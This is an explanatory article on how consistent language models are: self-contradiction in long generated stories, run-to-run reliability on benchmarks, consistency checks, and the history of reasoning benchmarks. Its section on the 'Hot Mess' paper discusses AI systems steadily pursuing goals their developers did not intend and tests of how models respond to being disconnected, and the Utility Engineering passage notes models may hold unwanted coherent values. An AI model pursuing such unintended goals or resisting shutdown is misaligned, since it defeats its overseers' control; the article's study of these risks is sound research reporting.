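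Within a single model, errors also increased roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Correlation measures how closely errors followed length, not how fast they increased, so Claude's lower figure does not mean that its long stories were more consistent.

Contradictions often appeared far from the fact they contradicted. The average gap was 31 per cent of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30 per cent for those about dates. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,700 words, more than twice the length of GPT-4o's average story. The gap was only 5 per cent for confusions of narrative perspective, such as a slip from "I" to "she".

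Two Qwen models were also less certain of the next token in passages with errors. Their entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities, was 12 and 19 per cent higher there than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy as a signal to stop and check. But names and numbers are probably harder to predict than other words even when they are right, so this signal might flag many correct passages.

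### How far can the checker be trusted?

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a language model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted. It found 55 per cent of the planted errors, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. It did worst on narrative style, where it found 35 per cent of the planted errors.

Two professional web novelists found fewer than one in five of the planted errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is better than expert readers. But the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so a careful editor might find many more.

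The figure of 88 per cent may not apply to ordinary stories, which contain far fewer errors. In the test, 72 of the checker's reports (0.36 per story) matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real mistakes. In GPT-5's stories, the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story in total, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of them.

Three of the five sample detections that Li and colleagues print look doubtful. In one, the narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says it has been about six years. The checker treated the first statement as meaning ten years of hitchhiking, but both statements could be true if the story is set in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in one passage and full of life in a later one, but the later passage appears to describe an earlier night. In the third,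 the checker reported a switch from third person to first person because of a sentence about a trembling cabin, but a first-person narrator could easily have written that sentence.

The checker also counts deliberate contradictions as errors, such as those setting up a surprise ending. Judge models tend to rate familiar styles higher, which might help GPT-5 against Claude or DeepSeek, but hardly against GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. If the checker misses more contradictions in longer stories, as a human reader might, the densities make GPT-5 look more consistent than it is. These problems probably can't explain the sixfold gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but smaller differences in the table could easily be due to the checker.

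### When does the first contradiction appear?

An error count for a finished story does not show how long the story stayed consistent. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test in which models write a story in up to 20 steps, as in a text adventure game. Each story starts with five characters in a setting such as Hamlet's Elsinore or the Chinese city of Bianjing in 1100. After each step, the model offers three actions for the main character, and a random sequence fixed in advance determines which one the character attempts.

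A step counts as a contradiction only if earlier text established a fact, the new step states something incompatible about the same thing at the same time, and nothing in the new step explains the change. For example, a character who lost an arm in step 3 cannot clap in step 9 unless the story has given her a new arm. Three judge models vote on each step. In a check on 120 stories, the majority vote agreed with human labels in 85.7 per cent of cases.

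Many stories stopped early for technical reasons, such as output in the wrong format. A story that stops at step 8 might have contradicted itself at step 9, so it would be wrong to count it as consistent for all 20 steps. Chen and colleagues therefore borrow a method from medical research, where patients often leave a study before it ends. If Yₖ stories reach step k without an earlier contradiction, and Dₖ of them have their first one at that step, the estimated share still consistent after step t is

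S(t) = (1 − D₁/Y₁) × (1 − D₂/Y₂) × … × (1 − Dₜ/Yₜ)

Suppose 100 stories complete step 1 and two of them contain a contradiction. If 90 of the remaining 98 complete step 2 and three of those contain a contradiction, S(2) is 0.98 × 0.967, or about 0.95. The consistency score is the average of S(t) over the 20 steps, multiplied by 100.

Twelve models each attempted 504 stories. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest consistency score, 99.0. In its group of six frontier models, only 43.9 per cent of the first contradictions found by step 20 had appeared by step 10, so a ten-step test would have missed more than half of them. In a group of six Qwen models, most of them older and smaller, the figure was 63.1 per cent.

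The frontier figure suggests that the risk of contradiction grows as a story gets longer. The judges found a contradiction in about 15 per cent of the frontier group's stories. If the risk had been the same at every step, about 52 per cent of first contradictions would have come in the first ten steps. The difference between that and the observed share is more striking because some stories ended early, which left fewer to go wrong in the later steps.

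Finding no contradictions in a model's short texts is therefore weak evidence that its long texts are consistent, especially for the best models, whose contradictions tend to come late. Short texts also make it hard to tell models apart. At the contradiction rates Li and colleagues measured, 100 texts of 500 words each would contain between three and four contradictions on average if GPT-4o wrote them, and most likely one or none if GPT-5 did. A tester would need many more short texts to measure the difference, and would still miss any contradiction that takes thousands of words to develop.

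Models can also stay consistent by writing stories in which very little happens, so Chen and colleagues separately score how much the plot, characters and world develop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average development score but was less consistent than GPT-5.6-sol. When separate copies of a frontier model decided what each minor character would do, the development score rose by 14.6 points and consistency fell by 2.7. Keeping a running record of the state of the world did not reliably improve consistency, perhaps because the models could already see the whole story so far.

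### Do the parts of a story connect?

A story can avoid every contradiction and still read like a list of unrelated events. Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, measured how the parts of stories connect. They had five models write stories for 60 image sequences, each of which already had a human-written story. Each score in the table lies between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What raises the score | Humans | Models |
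|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference | Many mentions of a few people or things | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of links | Different kinds of link between neighbouring parts | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Topic change | A new topic from one part to the next | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Character persistence | Characters who stay in the story throughout | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Match with the images | Mentions of characters when they are in the picture | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
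| Average of the five | | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |

The human stories scored highest on every measure except how well they matched the images, where GPT-4o did best. The human writers also linked events by cause more often, while most of the models relied more on chronological order.

These results show that the models' stories differ from human ones, but it is debatable whether they show that the models' stories are less coherent. A text that changed topic with every image would get the top score for topic change. None of the measures detects contradictions, so a character who dies at the second image and speaks at the fourth would improve the persistence score.

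Length may also affect the scores, since the models' stories averaged 177 words and the human ones 76. A longer text can bring in more people and things, which lowers the score for repeated reference. With a more detailed prompt, the models' stories averaged 203 words and the human ones 165, and the human lead over GPT-4o was smaller, at 0.48 to 0.46.

Lappin, who worked on the study, also reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that the human stories had much higher perplexity than the models' stories. Measured with Qwen3-VL, the human stories' perplexity was 13.6, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories. He suggests that human writing is more original and may reflect deeper understanding. This goes further than the measurements support, because higher perplexity shows only that the human stories were harder to predict, and gibberish is also hard to predict.

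### Do models notice an incoherent story?

Model-based checkers are useful only if models can recognise incoherence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, December 2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, which makes no sense in the version where she is a vegetarian.

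All six models assigned the crucial sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version of the story. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program for extracting information from a model's internal activity, to tell the two versions apart. Its accuracy was 80 to 96 per cent just after the crucial sentence, depending on the model, but fell to between 60 and 82 per cent by the end of the story.

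The models' stated ratings of coherence, on a scale from 1 to 7, were much less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the incoherent ones 4.61, the widest gap among the six models. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, respectively. Two small reasoning models did not solve the problem, and sometimes objected to harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

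One possible explanation is that the models register the conflict and then lose track of it. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge another, that the probe may have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A good plot twist is also surprising, and they could not use their stories to distinguish surprise from incoherence.

All the models were open, and four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They also cast more doubt on simple ratings than on the checker in ConStory-Bench, which searches for specific kinds of conflict and must quote both conflicting passages. A model asked only to rate coherence may give a high score to a story that contradicts itself.

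### From one page to thirty

In 2019, OpenAI wrote that its selected GPT-2 samples showed "coherence over a page or more of text". The samples were coherent in subject and style, but all eight contained mistakes. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, fewer than a thousand words. By the end of a longer story, it would have had no access to the opening.

GPT-5 averaged 0.09 reported errors per story across 1,990 stories of about 30 pages each, with no selection of the best. That is one reported error in about 88,000 words, the length of a novel. If the checker found only 55 per cent of the errors and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be one in about 49,000 words. No one seems to have scored GPT-2 in the same way, but the difference between the two models is far too large for the scoring to explain.

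Newer models have therefore gone well beyond the 2019 finding, and a coherent page is no longer hard for them to write. The old failures are rarer and now appear in longer texts, where characters still change eye colour and dates still conflict. GPT-5's rate of contradictions can't safely be extrapolated to a whole novel, because the risk seems to rise as a story goes on. Neither ConStory-Bench nor *When Stories Evolve* has results for the strongest models of November 2026, which may stay consistent for longer still.

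## Does a model give the same answer every time?

A model can contradict itself within one story or answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Many benchmarks can't detect differences between runs, because the tester asks each question once and reports the share of right answers.

Two models can both score 90 per cent on a test but differ in how consistent they are. An erratic model might have a 90 per cent chance of getting any question right each time someone asks it. A steady model might always get the same 90 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. A tester who asks each question only once can't tell the two apart. People could learn which questions the steady model gets wrong and avoid them. The erratic model could be wrong about anything, but asking again would usually fix the mistake.

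### Right once or right every time

If a model is right with probability p on each independent run, its chance of being right at least once in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the same formula that applied to OpenAI's selected GPT-2 samples. The chance of being right in all k runs is

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly (p = 0.9) and makes five independent attempts (k = 5), the chance that at least one is correct is 0.99999, and the chance that all five are correct is 0.59. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the chosen figure for each question and takes the average.

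| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Right in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Right by majority vote of five runs | at least 99.1% | 90% |

Voting greatly improves the erratic model's score but doesn't improve the steady model's. The share of questions a model answers correctly at least once is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the tester also reports the share it answers correctly every time.

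Showing that a model is almost always right takes many runs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for repeated failures, the model must answer a question about 300 times without a mistake for us to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on that question is below 1 per cent.

How much a model's answers vary depends on the question, and testers can measure it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 50 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to each question in six benchmarks and split each set of 50 at random into two halves. The questions the model often got right in one half were mostly the ones it often got right in the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on every benchmark. The success rate on a question is therefore fairly stable, even though any single answer is partly luck.

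Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran 41 data science questions from university courses 100 times each. They scored each run from 0 to 3 according to whether it finished, whether the answer was right and whether the code worked. They measured how much the scores varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o at temperature 1, the variation was 0 on easy questions about preparing data, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 1.00 on hard questions about fitting predictive models, for which Ni and colleagues compare a single run to a coin toss.

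GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so these figures may not hold for newer models. The score also doesn't separate wrong answers from technical failures, such as unfinished runs. Still, the study shows that a single run can be very misleading on a hard task.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of much newer models. The benchmark, which Google published on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic, following instructions or everyday physics.

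The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of prompts right on a single try. They could also solve every family at least once in four tries. But they passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average when every answer had to be right. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the individual results:

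| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

Fable 5.2 was well behind on this test of reliability, although it had come first in Artificial Analysis's general ranking a week earlier. The weakest model could solve at least 98.5 per cent of families once, so it mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

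The drop from one try to sixteen is smaller than it would be if errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If it had the same chance on every prompt, it would pass about 70 per cent of families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. It is closer to the steady model described above than to the erratic one, although it doesn't fail any family every time.

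This matters for work that takes many steps, because small error rates add up, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, a chain of 23 steps will more likely than not contain a mistake. But this calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky and that the model never notices and corrects an error. If the mistakes are concentrated in a few kinds of step, many chains will contain no mistakes.

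Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Four of the five models came from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may be slightly harder for newer Google and Anthropic models than for newer OpenAI models. OpenAI's models took the top two places in the single-try ranking.

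The human comparison is also incomplete because people did not make repeated attempts. At least three of four people answered each original question correctly, and the average on a single attempt was 90.8 per cent, lower than the best models' scores. If people's errors were spread evenly, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. Their errors are probably not spread evenly, but we still can't conclude from the exam that people are more reliable than the best models.

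Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, partly because 58 per cent of the prompts include a picture. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31 per cent, and miscounted objects for 23 per cent. More reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that they often misread the image at the start and then reasoned from the wrong facts.

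### Steady mistakes and erratic mistakes

A model that makes the same mistake every time may need different treatment from one whose mistakes vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of mistake will dominate as models improve. Some researchers worry that a very capable AI system might steadily pursue a goal its developers did not intend. A system that fails differently each time would be more likely to cause accidents.

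They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far the answers from individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between runs.

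The calculation is simplest for a test that a model either passes (1) or fails (0). If it passes with probability p, its average result is p, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of exactly p.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
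| Right 90% of the time on every question | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last two rows are the erratic and steady models. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but one scores 0.9 and the other 0.

For pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence equals the share of failures that would come out right on a second run, because its formula is the same as the earlier one for retesting old failures.

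### What the Hot Mess experiments did

Hägele and colleagues gave models difficult science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, all multiple-choice. They also used 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, where unit tests check the model's code, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family.

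They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of solved examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each. They also prompted Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for each option, so that the answers could show uncertainty instead of being a single guess.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers' main version of the measure replaces squared error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which MAUVE also uses. The exact equality with p does not hold for this version, but they found similar patterns with a squared-error version.

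Their first finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, and variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer reasoning.

Those questions were also harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into those with reasoning longer than the median and those with shorter reasoning. The two groups had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions.

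This is good evidence that long reasoning and erratic errors go together, but not that one causes the other. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. So letting a model reason longer does not seem to make its mistakes more erratic.

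Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as model size increased, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. Gemma 3, another open family, followed the same pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

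The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there consistently.

### What a rise in error-incoherence means

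Error-incoherence can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. In the table above, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because bias falls even faster than variance.

Error-incoherence can also rise when the erratic errors have not changed. Suppose a model always fails 20 of 100 questions, gets 10 right half the time, and always gets the rest right. Its error-incoherence is 2.5/25, or 10 per cent. If a newer version always gets 15 of those 20 right and is otherwise unchanged, the figure rises to 2.5/10, or 25 per cent, even though the newer version makes fewer errors.

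This affects the second finding more than the first. Larger models are more accurate, so we would expect some rise in their error-incoherence. But models were less accurate on questions with longer reasoning, and in the simple case, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence. Its rise with reasoning length therefore needs another explanation.

The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions may just be due to wrong answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assumed the benchmarks don't contain. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to make a consistent mistake. Strong models make few real mistakes on easy questions, so even a small number of wrong keys could account for much of their remaining error and lower their error-incoherence.

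### The dispute over the paper

Hägele and colleagues predicted that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, published a blog post that compared this to people, who often fail "by being a hot mess".

The blogger RobertM objected to both in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that they switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". The criticism seems fair. The paper defines error-incoherence clearly, but it says in a heading that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes more incoherent". Most readers would take this to mean that such systems behave more erratically, which the measure alone can't show.

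RobertM believed that larger models were more coherent in most settings, and also complained in the first version of the post that the abstract emphasised settings where they were less coherent. RobertM edited the post after a reader questioned its account of the paper's results.

If a model keeps changing its answer to a question whose facts haven't changed, at least some of its reasoning must be unsound. A commenter on RobertM's post therefore went a bit too far in arguing that variance's share of error has "little or no connection" to being an incoherent reasoner. Still, this measure can't show where the reasoning went wrong, or whether the model would have noticed the conflict if it had seen its earlier answers.

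Another critic pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the critic was confusing the overall error rate with the share of errors due to variance. He wrote that companies try to reduce errors of every kind but make no meaningful effort to change the balance between bias and variance. He wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like.

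He is right about the arithmetic, and this limits what the paper can show. A model with high error-incoherence may fail very rarely. Judging how dangerous its failures are also requires knowing how often they happen and how much harm each one does.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. It criticizes the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length. Comparing long and short runs on the same question rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, differences in question difficulty, but does not show whether length causes the errors or merely accompanies them.

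According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The design of the multiple-choice tests partly supports the general point. The solved examples in the prompt changed between runs, so the variance includes the effects of both different examples and chance in choosing tokens. A lower temperature might reduce the effect of chance without changing the effect of the examples.

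These results are also a limited guide to how AI systems will fail. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that training had not taught the models a meaningfully different goal. The experiments therefore barely tested the situation that some people fear, in which a system steadily pursues a wrong goal. The researchers themselves worry that steady errors would dominate if developers trained a system toward a badly specified goal.

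Erratic errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. The researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but often not for actions, since an action such as deleting a file can't be undone and tried again.

### Checking answers without an answer key

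A check of logical consistency, which compares a model's answers to different questions, can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out a general method. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then looks for cases where the model's answers break that relation. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the football World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If the model doesn't, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

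Several simple checks work for any forecast. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities must also add up to one.

Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it will not. The two add up to 110 per cent, so at least one is off by five percentage points or more. Someone who bet according to these forecasts might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails. The bettor would spend $1.10 and get back one dollar, losing ten cents whether or not the bill passed.

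A model can pass such checks and still make poor forecasts. If it answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question, it would pass the first two checks but its forecasts would be useless. It would fail the third when there were three possible outcomes, because its probabilities would add up to 150 per cent. A good test therefore combines several checks and scores accuracy once the outcomes are known.

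Chance can also cause a violation. If a model's forecast for the bill varies between 50 and 60 per cent from run to run, a sum of 110 per cent may be an accident of sampling. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers would show whether the contradiction lasts. If the averages still added up to 110 per cent, the model would have a steady bias toward higher numbers that more runs would not remove.

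Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. For example, the models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year, which is impossible. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for criminal suspects, and it was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may do much better.

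Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It is not a language model, but chess allows very clear consistency checks. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, and neither does playing the only legal move. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the researchers measured how much its ratings of equivalent positions differed.

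| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they could lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed a forced checkmate. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0.

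The researchers ran Leela without any randomness, so it always gave the same position the same rating. It still gave different ratings to positions that a beginner could recognise as equivalent. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of these failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find bad cases turned up as many as nine times more failures than random sampling did, so a model that rarely fails on ordinary positions can still contradict itself often on others.

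### Do models have consistent preferences?

Consistency checks matter even more for preferences, because there is no right answer to compare them with. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it chooses C over A, its choices form a cycle and can't all come from one ranking. Choosing at random in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average.

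In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single scale of value better than smaller models' did, and concluded that as models grow, their preferences become more coherent and value systems emerge in a meaningful sense.

Critics have questioned whether such tests measure values at all, since answers to forced choices can depend on the wording and on the order of the options. A model that must answer A or B also has no way to express indifference. If a model always picks the first option, and the tester asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, every pair comes out as a tie. A single scale that rates all the options equally fits these ties perfectly, so the model would look completely coherent even though it only chose whatever came first.

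That can't be the whole explanation for large models if they clearly favour some outcomes whichever order the options appear in. But even stable choices might reflect what people usually write about the outcomes, and be a poor guide to how the model would act on a task. A stronger test would reword the options, allow "no preference" as an answer, and check whether the stated preferences predict the model's actions.

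Mazeika and colleagues' result is compatible with the Hot Mess finding about large models, because a large model could rank outcomes very consistently and still make erratic mistakes on the hardest science questions. A model can also have perfectly consistent preferences that its developers never wanted, in which case greater coherence would be bad.

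## How do reasoning benchmarks work, and how long do they last?

Most tests of reasoning have an answer key, though consistency checks can work without one. A benchmark's designers pick questions whose answers they know, and a program gives the questions to every model in the same way and counts the right answers. Choices at each stage can change the score, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions.

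### From an ability to a number

Winograd schemas are a simple example of a reasoning benchmark. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, which a program can do well on by bluffing. A schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The model must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" reverses the answer, so a program that always picks the trophy gets one of the two versions wrong.

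GPT-2 was a base model and might not have answered a direct question. Radford and colleagues therefore used a method that Trinh and Le had introduced in 2018. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to the results. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. Partial scoring uses only the words that come after the candidate. The two can disagree, as these invented figures show:

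| Candidate | Probability of the candidate | Probability of "is too big" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| the suitcase | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0012 |

Full scoring picks the suitcase because "the suitcase" is a more likely phrase at that point. Partial scoring compares 0.05 with 0.03 and correctly picks the trophy.

GPT-2 got 70.70 per cent of the 273 schemas right, or 193 of them. OpenAI gave the previous record as 63.7 per cent and the human score as at least 92 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent, which makes 70.70 look better than it is. A simple correction is

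score above chance = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0.41 for GPT-2 and 0.84 for people, so GPT-2 was about halfway between guessing and human performance. With only 273 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is more than five percentage points. Memorisation probably wasn't a large factor, because Radford and colleagues found only one schema that appeared in the training data in a context that gave away the answer.

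School arithmetic problems need a different procedure. This one is in the style of GSM8K, a problem set that OpenAI published in 2021: "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls. She sells 30 in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many rolls are left?" The tester usually puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model writes something like "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 30 = 18. Half of 18 is 9. The answer is 9." A script then takes the last number in the model's response and compares it with the answer key.

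This takes little computation, but a model that ends with "She has 9 rolls left after selling 39" would get no credit, because the last number, 39, would be taken as its answer. Testers can ask for a fixed format or have another language model decide whether the answer matches the key. Artificial Analysis extracts multiple-choice answers with text patterns and uses a model to check many of the open-ended ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

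Some models also refuse to answer some questions, so testers have to decide how to score refusals. A model that refuses nine questions out of 100 and gets 53 right scores 53 per cent if refusals count as wrong and 58 per cent if they are left out. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a third option, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top under that rule, but its standing fell when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

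The human score on a benchmark depends on who takes the test. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, online workers averaged 34.5 per cent, while the test's designers estimated that experts in each subject would get about 90 per cent. A model that scores 60 per cent is therefore well above the online workers' average but well below the estimate for experts.

### What each test was built to fix

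Researchers have usually written a new benchmark because models did too well on an old one, or did well for the wrong reasons. HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) replaced SWAG, a test in which a model chose the most sensible ending for a short description of an everyday event. Google's BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG within months of the test's release, partly by recognising the style of the machine-written wrong endings.

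To prevent this, HellaSwag used a method called adversarial filtering. It had a language model write many wrong endings for each description and trained a second model to tell them from the real one. It then replaced the endings that the second model spotted easily and retrained that model, repeating this until the model did little better than guessing. People then checked that the right answer was still clear. On the finished test, people scored 95.6 per cent and BERT scored 47.3 per cent, with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The filtering partly explains BERT's low score, just as LAMBADA's filter partly explained the low scores on that test.

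MMLU (2020) was much broader. Models had mastered earlier collections of language tests within about a year, and MMLU was meant to cover what people learn at school, at university and in professions such as law and medicine. Many of its questions test knowledge more than reasoning. Two sets of mathematics problems concentrated on reasoning. MATH (2021) has 12,500 problems from school competitions. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, but its problems take between two and eight steps, so a model can't usually get the answer by recalling a fact.

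BIG-bench (2022) was an attempt to find tasks that models could not yet do. More than 400 researchers contributed 204 tasks, and the best models scored below 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. Another team soon made 23 of the hardest tasks into a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

By then, a more basic problem was that question writers might not know enough to challenge the models. GPQA (2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were working toward them. Other specialists in the same field got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34 per cent, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions with especially reliable answers.

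ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, by contrast requires almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. After models improved on the first version, Chollet and his colleagues produced harder ones. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently a model learns to act in them. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of other models on ARC-AGI-3.

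| Benchmark | First score | Latest score found | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 63.7% (June 2018) | 90.1%, RoBERTa (2019) | about 1 year |
| HellaSwag | 47.3%, BERT (May 2019) | 95.3%, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3 years 10 months |
| ARC-AGI, first version | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 90.5%, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | about 5 years |
| MMLU | 43.9%, GPT-3 (September 2020) | 92.3%, o1 (September 2024) | 4 years |
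| MATH | 6.9%, GPT-2 (March 2021) | 97.3% on 500 of the problems, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3 years 10 months |
| GSM8K | 55%, GPT-3 with a trained checker (October 2021) | 96.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2 years 8 months |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.9%, Codex (October 2022) | 93.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1 year 8 months |
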